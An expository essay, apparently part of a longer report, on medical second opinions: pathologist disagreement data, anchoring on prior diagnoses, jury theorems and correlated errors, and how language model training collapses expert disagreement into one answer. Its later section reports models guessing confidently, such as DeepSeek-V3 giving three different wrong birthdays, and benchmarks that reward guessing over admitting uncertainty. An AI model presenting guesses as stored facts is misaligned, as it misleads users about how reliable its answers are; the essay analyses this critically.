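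The agreement rates that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, 75.3% overall and 48% for atypia, come from this study. Agreement with the panel was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue without atypia, and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts.

Twenty-seven pathologists read one slide that the panel classed as atypia. Nine called it benign, 13 called it atypia and five called it DCIS. A random pair of them would have disagreed 65% of the time. On a slide of invasive cancer, 28 of 29 pathologists gave the same diagnosis, so a random pair would have disagreed 7% of the time. A patient with two independent readings would have had a fair chance of learning that the first slide was hard to classify, and would rarely have been given a false reason to doubt the diagnosis on the second.

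The pathologists could partly tell which slides were hard. When they said they would want a second opinion on a slide, 63% of their diagnoses matched the panel's, compared with 82% on the other slides. A single expert who recorded such doubts in the report could therefore convey some of the uncertainty that a second reading would reveal.

Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, used the same readings to work out what effect second opinions would have. They took every possible combination of three pathologists who had read the same slide, more than five million if different orders are counted separately. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third broke the tie, and if all three differed, the researchers used the middle diagnosis in order of severity. Piepkorn, Longton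 and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, did the same for 240 moles and melanomas, with 187 pathologists.

The table gives the percentage of diagnoses that differed from an expert panel's, first with a single reading and then with a second reading of every slide and a third where needed. "Experienced" pathologists are those who read at least ten breast biopsies a week, and "specialists" have training or certification in skin pathology.

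| Slides and readers | One reading | With second and third readings |
|---|---|---|
| Breast, all pathologists | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Breast, experienced pathologists only | 21.5% | 14.3% |
| Skin, all pathologists | 47.9% | 44.8% |
| Skin, general pathologists only | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Skin, a general pathologist, then specialists | 52.8% | 40.7% |
| Skin, specialists only | 40.5% | 36.7% |

The extra readings removed about one in four misclassifications of breast biopsies, but about one in fifteen for skin. They helped less with skin because pathologists tended to choose a less severe diagnosis than the panel did, and a majority vote repeats a mistake that most readers make. Single readings of moderately abnormal moles differed from the panel's diagnosis 75% of the time, compared with 73% after the extra readings.

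Who reads a slide can matter as much as how many people read it. Skin slides read by a single specialist ended up in the wrong category 40.5% of the time, compared with 40.7% for slides read first by a general pathologist and then by one or two specialists. A patient who could choose would do as well by having a specialist read the slide first.

Not every slide needs a second reading. When breast pathologists obtained one only if they wanted it or their laboratory required it, misclassification fell to 19.2%, close to the 18.1% from rereading every slide. But atypia remained difficult: two pathologists disagreed on 56% of atypia slides, compared with 4% of invasive cancer slides, and more than a third of atypia diagnoses still differed from the panel's under each of the 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions.

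These percentages are too high for ordinary practice. Elmore and colleagues chose many difficult biopsies, so atypia made up 30% of their slides, compared with 4 to 10% of American breast biopsies. The pathologists also had only one slide per patient and could not order further stains or talk to a colleague. "Misclassified" here means only that a diagnosis differed from the panel's. Before they conferred, the three experts on the breast panel were unanimous on just 75% of the slides. In the 2015 study, Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' diagnoses do.

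### Whether the second opinion is better

The same difficulty affects nearly all the research on second opinions. *Obtaining a second opinion is a neglected source of health care inequalities* (Benbassat, 2019) identifies the main limitation of the surveys as the lack of any standard for which opinion was correct. When two doctors disagree, researchers usually don't know which one was right. The Mayo Clinic nevertheless described its comparison as a measure of "diagnostic error", which assumes that its own doctors were right.

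Patients tend to make the same assumption. In an Israeli survey that Benbassat discusses, 56% of people who had obtained a second opinion said it differed from the first, and 91% of these preferred the second. This is unsurprising, since many of them had sought a second opinion because they doubted or disliked the first.

Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues came closer than most to measuring benefit, but they measured expected benefit rather than actual outcomes. Pairs of physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering read the records and estimated how a typical patient would fare under each plan. The physicians were judging their own hospital's advice against that of other hospitals, which could have biased their estimates. The researchers recognised this risk, tightened their definitions to limit it, and said they did not mean to establish firm rates.

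They also recorded two cases in which seeking a second opinion seemed to do harm. One patient received chemotherapy that the reviewers thought was inferior. Another bled from a tumour while treatment was delayed for the second opinion, and needed a transfusion.

Whether a second opinion leads to more or less surgery also varies between settings. Among the 42 patients whom the New York reviewers thought better off, the second opinion removed or reduced surgery for 21 and added or extended it for six. But Jahanzeb cites an American study of 238 men with prostate cancer in which urologists recommended surgery to 71% of patients at first consultations and 91% at second ones, including men with low-risk disease. Perhaps men who already wanted an operation went looking for a surgeon. A patient can't assume that the second opinion corrects the first, because the result may depend on which kind of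 doctor gives it.

Some changes in diagnosis are easier to check than others. *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection* cites a study in which specialists at a major cancer centre reread breast scans from other hospitals. They disagreed with the first reading in 16% of cases, changed the patient's care in 7% and found additional cancers in 4%. Finding a cancer that the first radiologist missed clearly improves the diagnosis, even if it does not prove that the patient lived longer.

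Much less is known about how patients fare after treatment. In the German orthopaedic programme, about 60% of those who answered a follow-up question had taken the second specialist's advice, and they were no more satisfied with the result than those who had chosen another treatment. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because only about 300 of the 1,414 patients answered such questions and the two groups may have differed from the start. None of the 33 studies in Greenfield and colleagues' review had a control group or looked for unintended consequences.

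For the argument about AI answers, it matters less who was right, because disagreement can warn the patient that the diagnosis is doubtful whichever doctor is correct. German physicians interviewed for *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* saw such disagreement as a drawback because it leaves patients uncertain and unable to judge which doctor to believe. But if the case really is doubtful, the first diagnosis was already uncertain and the patient did not know it.

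### Second doctors who know the first opinion

In ordinary practice, a doctor giving a second opinion usually knows the first diagnosis, unlike the pathologists in the simulations. Joann Elmore, who led the breast studies, tested the effect of this knowledge in a randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). According to the University of Washington, 149 pathologists read a set of skin slides and then, a little over a year later, unknowingly read the same set again. The second time, the researchers showed them another doctor's diagnosis for some randomly chosen slides.

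The medical journal AJMC reports that pathologists who saw a less severe earlier diagnosis were 38% more likely to move to a less severe diagnosis themselves, and that seeing a more severe one had a slightly larger effect in the other direction. *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that the earlier diagnoses drew pathologists away from correct answers. The effect was similar among those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. The researchers recommended that anyone who wants an independent second opinion withhold the first.

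Surgeons behave similarly. *Are Second-Opinions Objective?* describes a survey in which 172 Israeli orthopaedic surgeons chose treatments for imaginary patients whose cases had no clearly best option. According to Americans for BGU's *Second Opinions May Be Influenced by the First Doctor's Opinion*, surgeons who learned that an earlier doctor had recommended a more invasive treatment were more likely to recommend one too. When they learned instead that the patient would later consult another doctor, they leaned towards conservative treatments such as physiotherapy.

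Because of these effects, real second opinions probably reveal less disagreement than independent ones would. But patient selection raises the published rates, because people with puzzling illnesses or doubts about their doctor are more likely to ask for a second opinion. In one study of 684 prostate biopsies that Jahanzeb cites, the diagnosis changed in 41% of cases when the urologist had asked for the second opinion and in 25% when the patient had. Heeg and colleagues found no such difference in Amsterdam. Nobody has measured the two biases together, so the usual figures could be too high or too low for an ordinary patient who consults two doctors independently.

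### Disagreement that doctors keep to themselves

A second doctor may also disagree and not tell the patient. In a Dutch study that Jahanzeb summarises, researchers interviewed 26 cancer and blood specialists about giving second opinions. The specialists avoided reporting minor discrepancies to protect their relationships with the referring doctors.

Consulting two experts therefore does not guarantee that the patient sees where they differ. A patient whose two doctors recommend the same operation may conclude that they agree on everything if the second does not mention that she would have graded the tumour differently or chosen another drug afterwards. The patient then misses disagreement that might have been informative, as does someone who gets a single answer from a chatbot.

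The comparison is limited because the interviews covered a small group in one country and concerned minor discrepancies. A doctor who thinks a patient needs no operation can hardly hide the disagreement, because the recommendation reveals it. The interviews therefore suggest that patients learn of most disagreements that would change their treatment, but of fewer that would only affect how confident they should be.

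Hospitals also combine opinions before the patient hears them. Heeg and colleagues explain that at every Dutch hospital that treats breast cancer, a board of specialists from several fields discusses each new patient and reviews second opinions from elsewhere. If the board splits five to four over a treatment, the patient may well hear only the chosen plan. Unlike a simple vote, though, a board lets its members explain their reasons and change one another's minds.

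### Who gets a second opinion

In surveys that Jahanzeb reviewed, between 6.5% and 42% of cancer patients sought a second opinion, depending on the country and the cancer. Those who do tend to be better educated and wealthier. In both Australian and American studies, uninsured patients were much less likely to obtain one. Several American studies found that Black patients obtained second opinions less often than white patients, though others found no difference. Among women with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), Latinas who spoke Spanish obtained them less often than those who spoke English.

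Doctors contribute to this inequality. Benbassat notes that they are more likely to tell young and educated patients that a second opinion is possible. Yet poor and elderly patients may have the most to gain from one, because they are more likely to have a serious disease when they report a symptom. Personal connections help too. *Seeking a second medical opinion* reports that a third of people in Israel who sought a second opinion chose the doctor on the advice of a friend or relative, and only 17% on the advice of their family doctor.

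Some patients don't want a second opinion. In *Second opinion opportunity declined*, Germans who had turned one down before planned surgery said they trusted their doctor and saw no reason to ask anyone else. Others are in shock, short of time or afraid of offending the doctor who will treat them. A chatbot has an advantage with patients who are afraid of offending their doctor, because they can question it without the doctor finding out.

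Many more patients want a second opinion than get one. In Japan, 79% of hospital patients in one survey said they would be willing to seek a second opinion about a cancer diagnosis, but only 1.6% of the more than 2.6 million cancer patients in a national study had done so. Jahanzeb suggests that fees and deference to doctors may be reasons. In a German study, 94% of patients wanted a second opinion, but only 20% knew that they could have one. A chatbot seldom replaces a second doctor for people like these, because few of them would have seen one.

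## The mathematics of combining judgments that share errors

If nine pathologists each classify about 70% of slides correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they tend to err on the same slides, the majority is right less often, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The 90% is the probability that at least five of the nine pathologists are right. There are 126 ways to choose five pathologists out of nine. The probability that a given five are right and the other four wrong is 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or about 0.00136, so the probability that exactly five are right is 126 times that, or 17.2%. The same calculation gives 26.7% each for exactly six and exactly seven, 15.6% for eight and 4.0% for all nine. These add up to about 90%.

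A larger panel does better because the extra judges correct wrong majorities more often than they overturn right ones. Suppose two pathologists join a panel of seven. They can change the result only if the seven have split four to three. The seven are wrong by four to three on 9.7% of slides, and both newcomers are right on 49% of those, so they correct about 4.8 slides in every hundred. The seven are right by four to three on 22.7% of slides, and both newcomers are wrong on 9% of those, so they make the panel wrong on about 2.0 slides in every hundred.

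The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. His *jury theorem* concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that the judges err independently and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of judges (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. With 25 judges who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority among nine judges is right 27% of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure further.

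The 90% figure is an average over slides on which the nine pathologists split very differently. Suppose that cancer is as likely as not before the vote, and that the pathologists are equally accurate on slides with and without it. Each vote for cancer then multiplies the odds of cancer by 7/3, and each vote against divides them by 7/3. About a quarter of slides would split five to four, and on those the majority is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single pathologist. The majority is right 93% of the time at six to three and 99.95% of the time at nine to zero.

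### Judges who share causes of error

Pathologists who never speak to one another may still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other shared causes, such as seeing the same evidence or working under the same distracting conditions. When one pathologist misreads a slide, the slide is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to misread it too. The followers in Goldman's argument, who repeat whatever their guru believes, are the extreme case.

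Suppose five slides in six are clear, and each pathologist reads a clear slide correctly 80% of the time. The rest are misleading, and each pathologist reads those correctly only 20% of the time. Each pathologist is still right 70% of the time overall. On slides of the same kind, their errors are independent.

A majority of the nine gets about 98% of the clear slides right but only 2% of the misleading ones. Overall it is right 82% of the time, compared with 90% when all errors are independent. A panel of a million would get almost every clear slide right and almost every misleading one wrong, so its overall accuracy could not exceed 83%.

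Correlated errors also make unanimity much less informative. When the nine split five to four in this example, the majority is right 70% of the time, as before. But when they are unanimous, they are right only 83% of the time instead of 99.95%, because a misleading slide can also produce a unanimous panel. Knowing how the panel split would still help a patient judge how far to trust the majority, but far less than if the errors were independent.

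Condorcet's theorem requires judges to make independent errors and to be right more than half the time. Errors are independent within each kind of slide, but we can't apply the theorem separately to each kind because judges don't meet the second condition on misleading slides. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a tension between independence and competence. The more finely we divide cases to make the errors independent, the more likely we are to find a group of cases on which most judges are wrong.

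A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allows for such cases, provided they are less common than equally helpful ones. Accuracy still rises with panel size, but it approaches a limit below 100%. The limit is the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the share in which they favour neither. In the example, the limit is five in six, the share of slides that are clear.

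Other theorems describe dependence by the correlation between each pair of judges. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), Krishna Ladha showed that Condorcet's conclusion can still hold when votes are somewhat correlated, as long as the average correlation across all pairs is low enough. A large and otherwise varied panel of pathologists can therefore still be reliable if a few of them trained together.

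### The effective number of opinions

The effect of correlation is easiest to calculate when judges give numbers instead of votes. Suppose nine radiologists each estimate the width of a tumour from a scan, and a surgeon later removes the tumour and measures it. Over many tumours, each radiologist overestimates as much as they underestimate. Each is typically off by s = 10 millimetres, meaning that their average squared error, or variance, is s² = 100.

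We can treat each radiologist's error as the sum of a part shared with the others, perhaps caused by a blurred scan, and a part unique to that radiologist. If any two radiologists' errors have correlation r, the shared part has variance rs² and the individual part has variance (1 − r)s². We can then derive the variance of the error in the average of n estimates in three steps.

1. The shared part is the same in every estimate, so averaging leaves its variance at rs².
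2. The individual parts are independent and partly cancel, so averaging reduces their variance from (1 − r)s² to (1 − r)s²/n.
3. Adding the two and rearranging gives the variance of the average's error:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors of n experts were independent, the variance of their average would be s²/n, where s² is the variance of each expert's error. A correlation of r between every pair of errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. For nine radiologists and a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 5.8.

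The *effective number of opinions* is how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. An average of m independent estimates has variance s²/m. If we set this equal to the variance above and solve for m, we get:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine radiologists whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to five independent ones, but at a correlation of 0.6 they are equivalent to only about 1.6. Averaging more radiologists' estimates can make the individual part of the error as small as we like, but it never reduces the shared part, whose variance is rs², where r is the correlation and s² is the variance of each radiologist's error. An average of 1/r independent estimates would have the same variance, so the effective number of radiologists can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.6, that limit is about 1.7, and the first two radiologists already provide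 1.25.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied these limits, mainly for errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low". According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they looked for the number of independent experts that would leave a decision maker with the same error variance as a group of dependent experts. That paper adds that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, although how much experts agree varies widely between fields. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that an exact equivalent number exists in some cases but can only be bounded in others.

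The same formula applies to AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among the errors of nine models, which implies that together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges.

The effective number describes how precise an average is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. In the panel with clear and misleading slides, for example, errors correlate at 0.24, so the effective number is 3.1. A majority of three independent pathologists would be right 78% of the time, but a majority of the panel's nine is right 82% of the time.

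Panels with the same error correlation can also differ in how often the majority is right. Suppose instead that all nine pathologists are right on 36% of slides, and that on the rest each has a 53% chance of being right, independently of the others. Each is still right 70% of the time, and their errors still correlate at 0.24, but the majority is right only 73% of the time. With more members, the majority's accuracy would approach 100%, because there are no slides on which most pathologists tend to be wrong, whereas the panel with misleading slides could never do better than 83%.

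Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable. To assess a panel's votes, we therefore need to know which judges err together and on which cases, as well as the average correlation.

Correlated errors also affect whom a patient should ask for a second opinion. If errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate judges, as Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove for yes-or-no questions in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*.

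When judges' errors are correlated, adding a less accurate judge can improve an average more than adding a more accurate one. Suppose a patient's first radiologist is typically off by 10 millimetres. Averaging her estimate with that of an equally accurate colleague, whose errors correlate with hers at 0.8, would reduce the typical error only to 9.5 millimetres. Averaging it instead with that of a radiologist elsewhere who is typically off by 12 millimetres, but whose errors are unrelated to hers, would reduce it to 7.8.

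### Why a panel that agrees more can be less accurate

The patient can see how far the radiologists' estimates differ from one another, but not how far they are from the true width. As with economists' inflation forecasts, the errors that the estimates share cancel out when we compare them, so the disagreement reflects only their individual errors.

For a whole panel, we can measure the spread by the variance of the estimates around their own average. Since only the individual errors contribute, its expected value is their variance:

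expected visible spread = s²(1 − r)

(This assumes that we divide the sum of squared differences by n − 1 instead of n. Estimates lie slightly closer to their own average than to the value they scatter around, and the smaller divisor corrects for this.)

A higher correlation therefore reduces the visible spread and increases the error of the average. The table shows both for nine radiologists who are each typically off by 10 millimetres. The last two columns are square roots of the variances, so they are in millimetres.

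| Error correlation | Effective number of opinions | Visible spread | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.5 |

When the correlation between the radiologists' errors is 0.6, their estimates are closer together than at 0.1, but the average of those estimates is typically almost twice as far from the truth. A patient who chose the panel whose members agreed more would therefore choose the less accurate one.

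This is compatible with the evidence that experts make more mistakes on cases that divide them, because the spread depends on both s and r. It can be wide because the case is hard, which makes s large and the average less accurate, or because the judges are fairly independent, which makes r small and the average more accurate.

If the same panel judges many tumours and its correlation stays at 0.3, the spread is a good guide to which tumours are hard. For easy tumours, with s = 5, the spread is about 4.2 millimetres and the average is typically off by 3.1 millimetres. For hard tumours, with s = 20, these figures rise to 16.7 and 12.3 millimetres. The X-rays that divided radiologists in the study by Elangovan and colleagues fit this pattern because the same panel read both the easy and the hard ones.

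Comparing the spreads of different panels is much riskier. If nine radiologists have a spread of 8 millimetres, their average is typically off by 3.8 millimetres if their errors correlate at 0.1, and by 10.2 if they correlate at 0.6. The patient can't work out the correlation from the nine estimates, so somebody has to measure it by comparing the radiologists' past estimates with the true widths. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend testing panels of AI models first on a small set of cases with trusted answers.

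### What the average leaves out

Suppose three radiologists estimate a tumour's width at 40, 50 and 75 millimetres, and it turns out to be 50. Their average is 55, which is off by 5. Three quantities describe how they did:

- The individual errors are −10, 0 and 25, so the average squared error is (100 + 0 + 625)/3, or about 241.7.
- The estimates differ from their own average by −15, −5 and 20, so their variance is (225 + 25 + 400)/3, or about 216.7. (Here we divide by n, with no correction.)
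- The squared error of the average is 5², or 25.

The last figure is the first minus the second, and this is true for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

To see why, we can write each radiologist's error as the distance from her estimate to the average, plus the distance from the average to the truth. For the radiologist who said 75, that is 20 + 5. Squaring gives 20² + 5² + 2 × 20 × 5. When we average the three radiologists' results, the last terms cancel, because the distances from the average (−15, −5 and 20) sum to zero. This leaves the variance of the estimates plus the squared error of the average.

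The American social scientist Scott Page calls this identity the *diversity prediction theorem*. It implies that the squared error of the average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. By this measure, a patient who uses the average therefore does at least as well as one who picks a radiologist at random would do on average.

Douven (2026) argues in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that more varied estimates do not necessarily make the average more accurate, even though the identity subtracts the variance, because its three quantities cannot vary independently. If the radiologist who said 75 had said 90, the variance would have risen from 216.7 to 466.7. But the average squared error would have risen more, from 241.7 to 566.7, and the average would have been off by 10 instead of 5. Douven also cites forecasting data from a 2021 paper by Sandro Reia and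 José Fontanari, in which a wider spread went with a larger error of the average.

According to Douven, the diversity that makes a crowd accurate is weak correlation between its members' errors, not a wide spread of estimates. Radiologists can give widely spread estimates because they are all bad at the task. If each radiologist is very accurate, their estimates will be close together even if their errors are nearly independent.

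Publishing only the average hides how much the experts disagreed. Estimates of 54, 55 and 56 millimetres average 55, and so do estimates of 5, 55 and 105. If a surgeon would operate differently on a tumour wider than 60 millimetres, the patient would want to know that one of three radiologists thought it was 75, and no calculation can recover that from the average. A report could keep much of this information by adding the lowest and highest estimates.

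But even a reader who sees all three estimates can't detect an error that the radiologists share. If the scanner had enlarged the image, so that each radiologist had estimated 20 millimetres more, the variance would still have been 216.7, but the average would have been off by 25 millimetres instead of 5. Discovering the problem would take outside evidence, such as a scan from a different machine.

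### A floor under the error

Turkmen and colleagues calculated how often a panel of AI models would still be wrong if it had unlimited members, all equally accurate and equally correlated with one another. In their theorem, each model judges whether a statement is true or false, and both are equally likely. The same reasoning applies to pathologists deciding whether a slide shows cancer.

Imagine that each judge has a score for how well they handle a given case, and that they err when the score falls below a cutoff. Scores follow the normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A judge who is right 70% of the time has a cutoff of about −0.52, because 30% of scores fall below that. Part of the score is common to all the judges and reflects how easy the case is, and the rest is the judge's own:

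score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × individual part

Each part also follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two judges' scores. The floor follows in four steps.

1. Once we fix the shared part, the judges' errors on the case are independent, so in a very large panel the share of judges who err settles at a definite value.
2. The individual parts are as often positive as negative, so half the judges score above √ρ × shared part and half below.
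3. More than half therefore err when √ρ × shared part is below the cutoff of −0.52, which happens when the shared part is below −0.52/√ρ.
4. The probability of this is the share of cases on which the majority is wrong, however large the panel.

In general, if each judge has accuracy a, the share of wrong answers approaches:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √ρ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value with a share p of the distribution below it.

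If each judge is right 70% of the time, the error floor is about 5% when ρ is 0.1 and about 24% when ρ is 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues estimated for 12 AI models on medical questions. At that correlation, adding unlimited judges would reduce the error only from 30% to 24%. The floor disappears as ρ approaches 0, which restores Condorcet's result, and rises to 30% as ρ approaches 1, where the panel does no better than one judge.

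In this model, majority vote is the best possible way to combine the answers, because the judges are all alike and treat true and false statements symmetrically.

The correlation ρ between scores is higher than the correlation r between errors. For judges who are right 70% of the time, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to an r of about 0.36. Putting a measured error correlation directly into the formula would therefore give too low a floor.

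The floor also depends on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution, which implies that some cases are hard enough to mislead most judges. Such cases limited the pathologists to 83% in the example with misleading slides. The example without such slides had no floor, although its errors were just as correlated.

Turkmen and colleagues checked whether this assumption fits real models. They simulated errors for the 12 models and compared how many were wrong at once in the simulation with how many had been wrong at once on the medical questions. The two patterns matched closely.

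When they combined the real models, the error fell to 16.3% with the best-chosen five and then rose as they added more. This result is weaker evidence for the floor than it looks, because the error could have risen even if the additional models had supplied useful information. Their method had to learn what each pattern of true and false answers implied, and 12 models can produce 4,096 patterns, many of which seldom or never occurred in their data.

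## How a language model turns many opinions into one answer

A language model learns from the writing of far more experts than any patient could consult, and those experts often contradict one another. The argument's second premise is that a single AI answer leaves out their disagreement. Whether that is true depends on what happens to the disagreement when the model is trained and when it generates an answer.

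### From a hundred specialists to one sentence

Suppose that of 100 specialists who treat a certain cancer, 60 recommend surgery and 40 recommend radiotherapy. A patient asks a chatbot which treatment is better. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to this split as it passes through the system.

| Stage | Surgery | Radiotherapy | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 60% | 40% | |
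| Training text | 75% | 25% | How many specialists hold each view |
| Model after its first training | 75% | 25% | Who wrote what, and who copied whom |
| Model after post-training | 96% | 4% | Most of the minority's share |
| Answer on the screen | 100% | 0% | The rest of the split |

People who write more have more weight in the text. In this example, each specialist who prefers surgery has published two articles and each who prefers radiotherapy has published one, so there are 120 articles for surgery and 40 for radiotherapy. If those who prefer radiotherapy had instead published four articles each and those who prefer surgery had published one each, most articles would favour the treatment that fewer specialists prefer. A leaflet that fifty websites reprint may count fifty times, although developers try to remove duplicates.

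In its first training, the model learns these proportions because of how the training procedure penalises it. For each word, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the sentence "The better treatment is" continues with "surgery" in 75% of the texts and with "radiotherapy" in the rest. If the model gives "surgery" a probability of p, its average penalty is:

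−0.75 ln(p) − 0.25 ln(1 − p)

The average penalty is lowest, at 0.56, when p, the probability the model gives to surgery, is exactly 0.75. It rises to 0.69 if the model gives the two words equal chances and to 0.79 if it puts 95% on surgery. At this stage the model therefore does best by reproducing the split in the text. But a probability of 25% looks the same whether it came from forty specialists or from one who wrote a great deal.

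Post-training rewards whole answers. Suppose 60% of the people judging a model's answers prefer surgery and 40% prefer radiotherapy, so recommending surgery gets an average reward of 0.6 and recommending radiotherapy gets 0.4. A model that recommends surgery 75% of the time averages 0.55, while one that always recommends it averages 0.6. A model therefore gets the highest average reward by always giving the more popular answer, even though 40% of the judges disagree with it.

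Developers often restrain this effect by also penalising the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. With the usual form of penalty, the best policy for the model is:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / weight of the penalty)

The old odds are 3 to 1 in favor of surgery, and the difference in reward is 0.2. With a weight of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, to 22 to 1, which gives surgery a probability of 96%. With a weight of 1, the probability would rise only to 79%. The developer's choice of weight therefore partly determines how much of the minority view remains.

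OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4 (2023), reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (post-training by reward) and less so afterwards. The model learned its probabilities from text, but text is presumably right about exam questions often enough to make those probabilities a fair guide to the truth as well.

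Concentrating probability on one answer can also help. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that models learn from their training text. If the 25% for radiotherapy had come from clinics selling a useless treatment, dropping that answer would help the patient and hide no disagreement among experts.

In the last step, the software selects one answer. If 100 patients ask the question, about 96 will read that surgery is better and about four that radiotherapy is. Each patient sees only one recommendation, so this step would hide the split even if post-training had left it at 60 to 40.

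Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the correct date is in the autumn. Any one of these answers looks like a fact that the model has stored, so only someone who asked more than once could tell that it was guessing.

The example simplifies real chatbots in two ways. Many search the web before answering, so the mix of views also depends on which pages they find. The training text also includes sentences such as "specialists disagree about whether to operate", so a model can learn to report the disagreement as well as to pick a side. Whether it reports the disagreement depends a good deal on which answers post-training rewards.

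### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage answers that express uncertainty.

1. Developers train models to do well on popular tests.
2. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".
3. Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right is worth more on average than "I don't know".

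Therefore, developers end up training models to guess.

The third premise is arithmetic, since a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues checked the second premise against ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit. The first premise is the hardest for outsiders to check, because developers disclose little about what they reward, though three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

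Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model scores 70 points to the first's 60, although it gave 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in a test's instructions how confident the model should be before answering, and penalising mistakes accordingly. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the bold model's score falls to 40 and the cautious model's stays at 60.

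At least one prominent ranking has since moved in this direction. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now bases 10% of its main index on accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and another 5% on not guessing on that test, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The cautious model would earn 11 of those 15 points and the bold one 7.

Human raters may add to the pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 paper, points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that post-training passes this preference on to the model.

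The argument about guessing concerns questions to which the model lacks the answer. Expert disagreement is a different problem, because the model might have learned, for example, that specialists split 60 to 40 over a treatment. But if the answer key lists "surgery", a reply that describes the split without choosing a side is likely to score no better than "I don't know". Test writers also have reason to avoid questions that experts disagree on, because there is no agreed answer to mark against. Such tests therefore give developers little reason to train models to report the disagreement they have learned about.

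### How alike the answers are

If training concentrates probability on one answer, models should repeat themselves even when many answers would be acceptable. Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that models do repeat themselves, and that different models also give similar answers. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor about time. They described two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

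In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and disputed that description. Of their 750 answers, 80.5% mentioned a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. Many other comparisons, such as a glacier or a candle, were rarer still. In 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from another group of models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. So there was one dominant answer and many less common ones. The answers were still very repetitive, since two drawn at random from the 750 would both mention a river about two times in three.

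Schaeffer and colleagues also objected to how the original study measured sameness. Jiang's team used software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will look alike by that standard. Schaeffer's team took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20 to 32% still passed the original study's threshold for strong similarity. The original study's same-request pairs passed two to three times as often, so some of the sameness remains after this correction.

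Neither team collected metaphors from people. If most people would also compare time to a river, the models may only be reflecting how common that comparison is in their training text, and post-training may not have made them favor it more. Metaphors are also a poor stand-in for diagnoses, since a model may name the same disease 50 times because the diagnosis is correct.

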